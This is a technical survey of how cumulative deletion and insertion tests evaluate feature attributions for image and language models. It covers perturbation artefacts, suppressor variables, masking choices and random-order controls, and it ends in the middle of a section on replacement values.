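# Distortions from cumulative input perturbation in tests of feature attributions

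## How step-by-step removal tests an attribution

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For example, if a model takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns the probability that the photograph shows a goldfish, the attribution scores each pixel's contribution to that probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as a function f from d features to one real number, and the attribution as a vector of d real numbers that shares out the credit for f(x). Researchers who work with images usually draw the scores over the picture as colours and call the result a heatmap or saliency map. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking.

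Dozens of methods compute such scores. Six of them come up again and again in the debate over how to test attributions:

- A gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how strongly the output would respond to a very small change there.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature.
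- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies.
- Grad-CAM takes the activations of the last convolutional layer of an image network, weights them by their gradients and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.
- RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average output over the trials in which it stayed visible.
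- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. The number of orders explodes with the number of features, so in practice software estimates it.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution therefore has to choose among the methods.

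### Why there is no answer key

Attributions have no labels to check them against, unlike predictions on a labelled set of test photographs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew the true importances would not need a method to estimate them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to establish correct attributions by generating images from explicit rules, but this limited them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

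Looking at the heatmap does not show whether the attribution is correct either, although many researchers stop there. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. A heatmap can look odd because the attribution is wrong, or because the attribution is right and the model relies on something odd. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced the method of the same name, gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly relies on the road, a correct heatmap has to highlight the road, and this will lower its score when it is compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

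Sarpong and Commey go further and hold that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. Each method has its own definition of an absent feature, and its scores are valid only relative to that definition. A removal test has the same limitation because it also needs such a definition.

### Replacing features and keeping them replaced

Removal tests put an intervention in the place of the missing answer key. If the features at the top of the ranking matter to the model, taking them away should hurt the output more than taking away others. But a network built for images of 224 × 224 pixels needs a value at every pixel, so the tester cannot leave any out and has to write something else in their place. This is the replacement value, for instance black, the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image; much of the literature calls it the baseline. Brunke, Agrawal and George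 (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, write the operation as

Φ(X, A, M) = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ A

Here X is the input image, A is an image of replacement values of the same size, and M is the mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where the mask is 1, and the pixel of A replaces it where the mask is 0. "Removal" in this literature nearly always means this substitution.

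Cumulative perturbation, also called incremental deletion, applies the formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the attribution on the intact input and sort the features by score.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record the output.
3. Set the mask to 0 at the first feature in the order (or the first batch of pixels), run the model again and record the output.
4. Leave that replacement in place, add the next feature to it and record again. Carry on to a fixed limit or until nothing of the original is left.
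5. Plot the recorded outputs against the share of features removed. This is the deletion curve. Reduce it to one number and average over many inputs.

The attribution scores come from the intact input and are not recomputed after each removal. By the fortieth step, the model is processing a heavily altered image, but the order of removal still follows the scores for the original.

### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion scores

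In 2015, Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced the test in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The paper proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output back through the network and divides it up layer by layer. They checked the scores on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from −1 for white to 1 for black. To "flip" a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the prediction for the true digit fall fast, while flipping pixels with scores near zero made it fall much more slowly.

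Two remarks in that paper anticipate later problems. Flipping the top-ranked pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, so part of the drop in the score for "3" plausibly came from strokes the flipping added. The paper also warned that photographs would need masks suited to their content, since a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, carried the procedure over to colour photographs. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and filled the patches with random values, one after another, in the order given by the heatmap. They named this order most relevant first, or MoRF. In their notation x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ), where rₖ is the k-th location in the ranking and g the replacement: each new image comes from the previous altered one and not from the original.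 Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC),

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L,

where L is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A ranking that puts the important patches first gives a steep fall and a large AOPC.

Samek and colleagues removed the first 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, from 5,040 images in each of three data sets. They also removed patches in random order as the random-ranking control. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets, while gradient maps did worse than random order on one of them. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, then used the test on an older kind of image classifier, and LRP again beat random orderings.

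With the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), a good ranking should keep the output high for as long as possible. Tomsett and colleagues credit this order to 2017 work by Arras and colleagues. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) treats MoRF as a check of whether the top features are necessary for the output, and LeRF as a check of whether they are sufficient without the rest. The catalogue lists about 75 papers that use some form of the test.

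Petsiuk and colleagues introduced what is now the most common form of the test. Their deletion score removes pixels in MoRF order until the whole image is blank, then takes the area under the curve (AUC) of the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good. Their insertion score starts from an image whose pixels have been replaced and restores the original pixels, most relevant first, so a high AUC is good.

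If insertion and deletion use the same replacement image, putting back the k most important of d features produces the same image as removing the d − k least important ones. Hence, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, inserting the most relevant features first (MoRF) is equivalent to deleting the least relevant first (LeRF) when the test runs through all the features. The equivalence doesn't hold in the setup of Petsiuk and colleagues, where deletion uses a constant value and insertion starts from a blurred copy. If the test stops early, insertion covers the end of the path near the replacement image, and deletion covers the end near the original. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it stays close to the real input, whereas insertion begins at an arbitrary blank image far from it. This advantage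 holds only in the early steps, since a complete deletion also ends at a blank image.

These scores can differ only slightly between methods. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME (another method that perturbs the input), 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding grey window. On a second network, VGG16, RISE led LIME by 0.0034, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.0025. A distortion of one or two hundredths that favoured one method over another could change the ranking.

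### A model for which the score depends on the ranking alone

The test is easiest to understand with an additive model, such as f = 3a + 2b + c. All three features equal 1 in the input, so the output is 6, and removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing a lowers the output by 3, removing b lowers it by 2 and removing c lowers it by 1, regardless of the order of removal, so the correct ranking is a, b, c.

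In MoRF order, the output goes from 6 to 3, 1 and then 0. With steps of width 1, adding the three trapezoids under the curve gives an area of (6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 7. The reverse order gives outputs of 6, 5, 3 and 0 and an area of 11. The other four orders give areas between these two.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 |
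| a, c, b | 6, 3, 2, 0 | 8 |
| b, a, c | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 8 |
| b, c, a | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 10 |
| c, a, b | 6, 5, 2, 0 | 10 |
| c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 11 |

A feature that contributes w to the output and is removed at step k adds w to the curve's height for the first k − 1 steps and an average of w/2 during step k, so it adds w(k − ½) to the area. The area is therefore smallest when the features with the largest w are removed first. The average area over all six orders is 9, which a random-ranking control would approach over many runs, so a ranking that scores below 9 is better than chance. AOPC, where higher is better, also favors the correct order, which scores 3.5 against 2.5 for the reverse.

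Even in this ideal case, the test score depends only on the order in which an attribution ranks the features. Attributions of (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1.9) both score 7, although the second is badly wrong about the size of the contributions.

### Three premises

The step from "the curve falls steeply" to "the ranking is correct" rests on three premises, all of which hold by construction in the example:

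1. Each drop measures the feature just removed.
2. Replacement removes the information that the feature carried and does nothing else.
3. Earlier removals do not change what later ones do.

The first premise is the interpretation of the curve that the test depends on. Only the other two premises support it, so it fails if either of them does.

Several distortions break the premise about replacement. Each produces a perturbation artefact, a change in output caused by how the tester replaced features rather than by the loss of their information. One source is distribution shift, in which the altered images differ from anything in the training data. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Dabkowski and Gal (2017) and Fong and Vedaldi (2017) had already pointed out that a drop in output might reflect unfamiliar inputs as easily as important features.

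The replacement value can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an oval region inserted on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon with high probability. Replacement can also remove too little information. Gevaert and colleagues observe that filling with the mean colour hardly changes a pixel that was already close to the mean, and that blurring may leave much of the information intact. The mask can add information too. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out that a mask that follows the content of an image draws a new shape into it. If that shape indicates the class, the result is class information leakage.

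Non-additive effects, or interactions, break the premise about earlier removals. If either of two patches is enough for the model to recognise the goldfish, removing the first doesn't lower the model's goldfish score, and the whole drop comes when the second is removed. Distribution shift can also break this premise, because the fiftieth grey patch is added to an image that already contains forty-nine.

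These distortions are not caused by the importance ranking, in an exact sense. Fix the model, the input and the order of removal r₁, r₂, and so on. Let wᵢ be the fall in output that comes from losing the information in feature i, and from nothing else, when the rest of the input is intact. If the three premises hold, the curve after k removals stands at f(x) minus the sum of w for the first k features in the order. The distortion at step k is the gap between the measured curve and this value. The order and the importances are the same on both sides of the comparison, so neither can account for the gap. (With interactions, measuring wᵢ on the intact input is a convention, since a feature then has no single effect.)

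A distortion of this kind can still differ between rankings, and the harm it does depends on that difference. Suppose that in the additive model every replacement lowers the output by an extra half point. The area then falls by 2.25 for every order. The correct ranking scores 4.75 and the reverse 8.75, still 4 apart, and a comparison with random order remains fair. Now suppose the output instead loses 5 points whenever c has been removed but its neighbour b has not, perhaps because the border between them looks like an edge. The correct order removes b before c, so its area stays at 7. The reverse order produces outputs of 6, 0, 3 and 0, which give an area of 6, so the worst possible ranking scores better than the best one.

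Single deletion avoids the accumulation. The tester replaces one feature or patch, records the drop, restores it and moves on to the next, then compares the list of drops with the list of scores. The "faithfulness" measure that Tomsett and colleagues examined uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and Hesse and colleagues use rank correlation. In the additive example the drops are 3, 2 and 1, and both correlations with a correct attribution equal 1. The test does not need the third premise, because no earlier removal is in place. It still needs the second, because even one black square may be unfamiliar to the model, so Hesse and colleagues first fine-tune the model on images with a single blanked patch. Rank correlation also allows comparison between different models, whereas a cumulative score can shift with the confidence of a model's outputs even when the ranking stays the same. However,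 single deletion does not measure the effect of removing several features at once. If either of two patches is enough to identify the goldfish, deleting each one alone produces no drop.

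## Lost information or damaged input

A deletion curve may fall because the model has lost information it needed or because the replacements have damaged the image. Hooker and colleagues argue that the usual test cannot separate the two:

1. A trained model can be expected to be accurate only on inputs that resemble its training data.
2. A partly erased image comes from a different distribution than the training images.
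3. A replacement value is uninformative only for a model that has learned during training to treat it that way.
4. So when accuracy falls on partly erased images, the cause may be lost information, unfamiliar input or a mixture of the two.

The first premise is weaker than it may look, because models often cope with inputs somewhat outside their training data. The argument depends mostly on the third. Ordinary training does not teach a network to ignore a grey square, so its filters respond to the square's edges and colour as they would to those of a real object. The conclusion gives a reason to doubt the curve, but does not show how much of the fall is due to damaged input.

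*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a two-feature classifier. The training data determine its decision boundary where there are data points. Elsewhere, the boundary depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Setting a dispensable feature to zero cuts the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

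For example, suppose x is close to 1 in the first class and close to 3 in the second, while y equals 2 in every training example. The rules "first class if x < 2" and "first class if x < y" both classify the training data perfectly. Now replace y with 0. The first rule still classifies every example correctly, but the second assigns every example to the second class and is right half the time. Since y never varied, it held no information about the class, so the whole drop in accuracy is an artefact of the perturbation.

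### Each step starts from an altered image

Because replacements accumulate, the drop at every step after the first, f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), is the difference between the model's outputs on two altered images. If replacing patch i changes its pixels by a squared distance cᵢ, the altered image is at a squared distance c₁ + … + cₖ from the original after k steps. This sum never shrinks, so later steps test the model on images further and further from the original photograph.

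In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. As the black patches accumulated, its predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little connection in meaning to the original ones. A quarter is 49 of the 196 patches, so at step 50 the tester is often measuring how one more black square affects a prediction that no longer has much to do with the object in the photograph.

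Accumulation also limits how much replacing later features can reduce accuracy, since accuracy cannot fall below zero. If the first fifty replacements have already brought it close to zero, replacing the fifty-first patch barely lowers it further, however important that patch was in the intact image.

### What the ImageNet comparison proves

Hooker and colleagues tested how much of a drop in accuracy missing information could explain. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour. They then trained networks of the same design from scratch on images altered in the same way. These networks averaged 63.53% accuracy over five training runs.

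The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contains enough information to classify nearly two thirds of the photographs. Missing class information can account for at most 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. It lost the other 63 because it failed to extract information that was still in the images.

The comparison does not prove that all 63 points are an artefact. The grey pixels themselves may have disrupted the original network's predictions. Or that network may have depended on information that was removed, such as fine texture across neighbouring pixels, while the new networks learned to do without it. In the second case, the drop is what a removal test is supposed to detect. Retraining changes the weights, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The experiment also removed pixels only in random order, so the gap alone does not show whether the damage favours one attribution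 over another.

A comparison that keeps the weights fixed is more informative. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, which passes the mask through the network together with the image. At each convolution, it pads the edge of the unmasked region with averages of neighbouring values and keeps the masked region out of the computation. With layer masking, an ordinary ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy when half of the 16 × 16 patches were removed at random. The area under its accuracy curve, from no patches removed to all removed, was 0.577 with layer masking and 0.181 with black patches.

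Both conditions use the same weights and remove the same share of the image, so the remaining patches must have been sufficient for the network in many cases where it failed on the blackened image. This is direct evidence of damaged input, but it doesn't show how much of the 63 points is due to damage and how much to lost information, because a 16 × 16 patch preserves the local texture that Hooker and colleagues destroyed by removing single pixels.

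### Sixteen features with shared noise

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial data set in which they knew the informative features. Each example has 16 features and a label that depends on a hidden number z:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise.

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only the first four features depend on z. The number η is noise that all the features share, in proportions given by d, and ε is separate noise for each feature. All of these random quantities follow a standard normal distribution. The model is linear and fitted by least squares.

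Hooker and colleagues then tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining makes a worthless ranking look good.

The fitted weights suggest a different interpretation of the fast drop. Least squares multiplies the inverse of the features' covariance matrix by their covariances with the label. Those covariances are proportional to a, because only z connects the features to the label. The covariance matrix is aaᵀ/100 + ddᵀ + I/100, where I is the identity matrix. The first term only rescales the solution, and inverting the other two gives

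w ∝ a − d · (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01).

For an uninformative feature, aᵢ is zero but the second term generally isn't, so the feature gets the weight −dᵢ(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01). These weights help cancel the shared noise. The noise's total coefficient in the model's output is w·d = 0.01(a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is close to zero.

For example, suppose the four informative entries of a equal 1, and every entry of d equals 1 except the fourth, which is −1. Up to a common factor, the weights are then 0.875 for the first three features, 1.125 for the fourth and −0.125 for each of the other 12. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution. Replacing a feature sets it to 0, its mean.

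| Features removed | Accuracy with the original weights | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| The 12 uninformative ones | 57.7% | 83.3% |
| The 4 informative ones | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Removing the 12 uninformative features leaves the signal from z unchanged but raises the coefficient of the shared noise from about 0.001 to 1.5, which accounts for the 27-point fall. The model does worse because it used those features to cancel the noise, not because of strange edges or an arbitrary boundary far from the data. A refitted model recovers because the four remaining features contain different amounts of the noise, so it can cancel the noise using them alone.

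Part of the drop without retraining therefore reflects the model's real reliance on the removed features. The size of the drop depends on using zero as the replacement. If the tester instead filled in the 12 features with their best linear predictions from the other four, the original weights would give the same output as the refitted model. The test without retraining still favours the correct ranking in this example. Removing any one informative feature lowers accuracy to 60% or less, while removing one uninformative feature lowers it only to 82.4%.

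### Informative in the data or used by the model

Statisticians call a feature like these 12 a suppressor. It has no statistical relation to the target, but it helps a model remove noise from a feature that is related to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the quantity to predict and d is a disturbance. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model then needs the patient's age to interpret the blood pressure.

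Such features can be important to a model without being related to the target. In a similar two-feature model, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) lists only the first feature as related to the target, but both as influential in the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that an optimal model has to use suppressors where they exist, but they favour counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that criterion, an attribution should give x₂ a score of zero. An attribution of the model's prediction should instead rank x₂ equal to x₁, and a removal test without retraining measures this influence on the prediction. A tester who has not decided which kind of importance to test can mistake a correct measurement of the model for an artefact.

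Clark and colleagues show that attribution scores do not establish whether a perturbation removes information or damages the input. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it was absent from training. Five attribution methods typically gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three conditions. The difference between the first two conditions explained no more than 3% of the variation in the watermark's score.

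If a tester deletes that watermark, the first network loses a clue to the class. The second may lose a reference that helped it correct the pixels underneath, and the third loses an object that was absent from its training data. The three outputs could therefore change in quite different ways, even though the watermark had the same high rank in each case.

### An attempt to bound the artefact

In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) tried to estimate the damage without retraining. They used a trained ResNet-50 and replaced pixels in the ImageNet validation images with values from a blurred copy of each image. They set the blur radius to 14 because accuracy should fall to zero on a completely blurred image.

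Let F be the area above the accuracy curve in MoRF order, up to a chosen share of removed pixels, and U the same area in LeRF order. Larger values mean a greater accumulated loss of accuracy. Brocki and Chung split each into a part caused by lost information and a part caused by artefacts:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

Only F and U are measurable, while F_I is what a comparison of attributions needs. The estimate takes three steps.

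1. Assume that losing information never improves accuracy, so U_I is not negative and U_A ≤ U. If the artefact depended only on the number of replaced pixels, F_A would equal U_A, and U would be an upper bound on it. This bound is useful because removing the least relevant pixels first costs little accuracy.
2. Allow for the possibility that the most relevant pixels form a more damaging pattern than the least relevant ones. To measure this, give each image a mask computed for a different, randomly chosen image, and shift the mask by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The shift counteracts the tendency of ImageNet objects to sit in the centre. A borrowed mask should have no relation to what matters in the new image, so both orders should remove equal amounts of information. Any difference between the areas, F^s − U^s, then estimates F_A − U_A.
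3. Add the two quantities. With Δ for the difference in the second step, the bound is F_A ≤ δ = U + max(Δ, 0), and the information part lies between F − δ and F.

For U and U^s, Brocki and Chung always use squared SmoothGrad, a variant that squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them. It had the smallest U of the methods they compared and so gives the tightest bound. With 40% of the pixels removed, the results in hundredths were:

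| Ranking | F | Bound on the artefact, δ | Interval for F_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Random order | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Only the intervals for the two versions of SmoothGrad overlap. With 20% removed, SmoothGrad came first, and all four methods again beat random order. Brocki and Chung conclude that artefacts are too small to prevent a meaningful ranking of the methods.

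That conclusion depends on assumptions that can fail, above all that the two parts add. The bound requires the damage to reduce accuracy by the same amount whether or not the important pixels are also missing. Defining F_A as whatever remains after subtracting F_I does not guarantee this.

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly as long as a score stays above zero, and the score starts at 10. Losing the object's main features lowers the score by 6, and the damage from blurring lowers it by 5. Either loss alone leaves the prediction correct, but together they make it wrong. In LeRF order there is only damage, so accuracy does not fall and U is zero. If the borrowed masks also show no difference between the two orders, δ is zero and the method attributes the entire fall in accuracy in MoRF order to lost information. But the same loss of information would not have changed the prediction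 on an undamaged image. Accuracy is especially prone to this problem because it changes only when a score crosses a threshold.

The upper end of the interval can also fail, because it assumes that the artefact lowers accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a black mask in the shape of an obelisk or a pair of sunglasses can help a network classify the covered object correctly. In that case, F_A is negative and F_I is larger than F. Tests with borrowed masks do not detect this effect, because a mask made for a different object has a different outline.

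The assumption that borrowed masks remove equal amounts of information in both orders is also open to doubt. A 10-pixel shift hardly moves a mask away from the centre of a 224-pixel image. A compact mask can also hide a whole object part, whereas masking scattered pixels leaves neighbours that still show much of the same content. The intervals are best taken as estimates that hold if damage and information loss are roughly independent, not as guaranteed limits.

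### Damage that cancels and damage that depends on shape

If the two parts do add, the difference between the scores of two attributions, P and Q, is

F(P) − F(Q) = [F_I(P) − F_I(Q)] + [F_A(P) − F_A(Q)].

Damage that depends only on the number of pixels removed is the same for P and Q, so the second bracket is zero. This shared artefact cancels, as the extra half point per replacement does in the additive model.

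This works only while the output can still fall. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested attributions for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When patches were filled with a black value far outside the normal intensity range, the area under the deletion curve was between 0.346 and 0.358 for the attribution methods and 0.355 for random order. The paper then blocked the transformer's attention to the removed patches instead, which requires no fill. Random order now scored 0.512, and the two best methods scored 0.336. The black fill had reduced the gap between random order and the best score from 0.176 to less than 0.01. The classifier was only moderately accurate (57% on three classes), but both tests used the same classifier and attributions.

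Jain and colleagues obtained a similar result with LIME. When they blacked out patches of a ResNet-50's input, choosing the patches by the network's own explanations changed its predictions about as fast as using explanations made for other networks or random ones. This could mean that the test failed or that the explanations were poor, since LIME also works by blacking out parts of the image. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so they could drop patches from its input instead of blacking them out. Using the network's own explanations then changed its predictions clearly faster than using the others.

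A more serious problem arises when the damage depends on the shape of the removed region. An image of 14 × 14 patches has 364 borders between neighbours. Blacking out one solid half (98 patches) creates 14 borders between black and original patches, while blacking out 98 patches at random creates about 183 on average. For a network that responds strongly to edges, the two images are very different, although the same number of pixels is missing.

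Balasubramanian and Feizi measured the consequences by removing parts of ImageNet photographs, either at random or in the order given by ready-made saliency maps. They removed square patches and two kinds of superpixels (irregular segments that follow the image's colours and contours). The numbers are areas under the accuracy curve of a ResNet-50 that was not retrained, so a lower value means a more damaging removal order.

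| Parts removed | Black fill, random order | Black fill, most salient first | Layer masking, random order | Layer masking, most salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 patches | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.577 | 0.484 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.542 | 0.294 |
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.551 | 0.159 |

With black square patches, the random ranking beats the saliency maps by a wide margin. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to form one connected region. The saliency maps beat the random ranking when the same patches are removed by layer masking, and the random ranking never wins when superpixels are used. A tester who used only black squares would have concluded that the saliency maps were worse than a random ranking.

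Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found the same pattern with single pixels on another network, VGG-16. At the start of the curve, removing pixels at random lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order Grad-CAM ranked them. Gradient maps and two related methods, which pick out isolated pixels, did better than methods that, like Grad-CAM, mark connected regions.

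One experiment separated the effect of scatter from that of information by removing pixels at random within a region selected by Grad-CAM. This beat both removal in the usual Grad-CAM order and random removal across the whole image, so the scatter and the choice of region both contributed. The advantage over the usual order was largest when about half of the region was gone, which is consistent with an effect of edges. If a share p of the pixels is missing at random, the expected number of borders between missing and remaining pixels is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at one half.

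Brocki and Chung's bounds show the same pattern. They are largest for random order, followed by gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, and smallest for the two SmoothGrad variants, whose masks are more concentrated. In a comparison, this kind of damage favors attributions that scatter their top pixels, whether or not those pixels matter more to the model.

### What a random-ranking control can correct

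Subtracting the random-order curve from a method's curve removes the artefact they share, except for the compression near the floor. It also helps avoid mistaking a steep curve for a success when any order would have produced one. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends a scale with random order at one end and the best order that a brute-force search can find at the other.

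The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) holds that random order should on average be the worst strategy if removal only destroys information. This is slightly too strong, because removing the least important features first does worse than random, as in the additive example with an area of 11 against 9. But an attribution that reflects the model at all should usually beat random order, so a result like 0.340 against 0.181 is a warning sign. The cause may be a bad attribution or damage from scattered patches, and the random-order control cannot distinguish between them.

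Removing pixels in random order scatters the removals about as widely as possible, which can damage the input more than removing solid regions does. Subtracting the random-order result from the score of a method that removes solid regions then takes away too much and makes the method look worse than it is. A fairer control would remove pixels in the same shapes as the method, but place those shapes without using information about where the important pixels are.

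If the tester made a separate set of Brocki and Chung's borrowed, shifted masks for each attribution method, the difference F − F^s would remove the damage typical of that method's masks. It would not correct for mask outlines that reveal the class of a particular object, or for damage that grows worse once the important pixels are gone. No such control can distinguish a feature that is informative about the class from a suppressor, since perturbing either one causes a real drop.

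### Equal amounts of text for language models

Tests of language-model attributions can have an even simpler problem, which is that the methods they compare remove different amounts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" tests, which randomly keep each word's vector or set it to zero instead of removing words in a fixed order. The probability of keeping a vector is the word's attribution score, scaled between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version, Soft-NS, measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to those for the full text.

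The expected number of surviving words is the sum of the scores. An attribution that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text and gets a better result. On IMDb film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and had a Soft-NS of 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, and it kept 62 words.

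Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target π. All methods then keep the same expected share of the words, and the order of the scores does not change. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models they tested.

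The companion test, which removes high-scoring words and checks for a large change, gave a less clear-cut result. Random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. In both tests, the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions rank their top words wrongly.

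Cumulative deletion already fixes the number of features removed at each step, so it does not need this correction. But deleting the same number of words can remove different amounts of information, as when "boring" rather than "the" is deleted from a film review. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with some of its word vectors set to zero may still differ from anything a language model normally processes.

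## How the replacement value and other settings change the result

Anyone who runs a removal test has to choose values to replace the removed pixels. The usual advice is to choose neutral ones. Under the definition that Brunke and colleagues take from the literature, a replacement is neutral if the model's output for the class is close to zero on an image made entirely of replacement values. Black, mid-grey and heavily blurred images can all meet this condition, and the choice among them can determine which attribution scores best.

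### Does a neutral replacement exist?

The condition is easy to meet for a classifier with a thousand classes. A photograph of a teapot, for example, also gets a goldfish probability close to zero, but pieces of it would hardly be a neutral replacement for parts of a goldfish image. A stricter condition would require nearly equal scores for all classes on the fully replaced image. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried common replacements on a ResNet-50 and found that the network confidently assigned most of the resulting images to some class. Brunke and colleagues point out that even an all-zero input activates such a network, because its layers add constant bias terms.

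A replacement that met the stricter condition could still fail during the test, because nearly every step uses a partly replaced image. For example, the model f = a + b outputs 5 when a = 3 and b = 2. Replacing both features with 0 gives an output of 0, and so does replacing a with 2 and b with −2.

| Replacement for (a, b) | Output when both are replaced | Drop from replacing a alone | Drop from replacing b alone | Area, a removed first | Area, b removed first |
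|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

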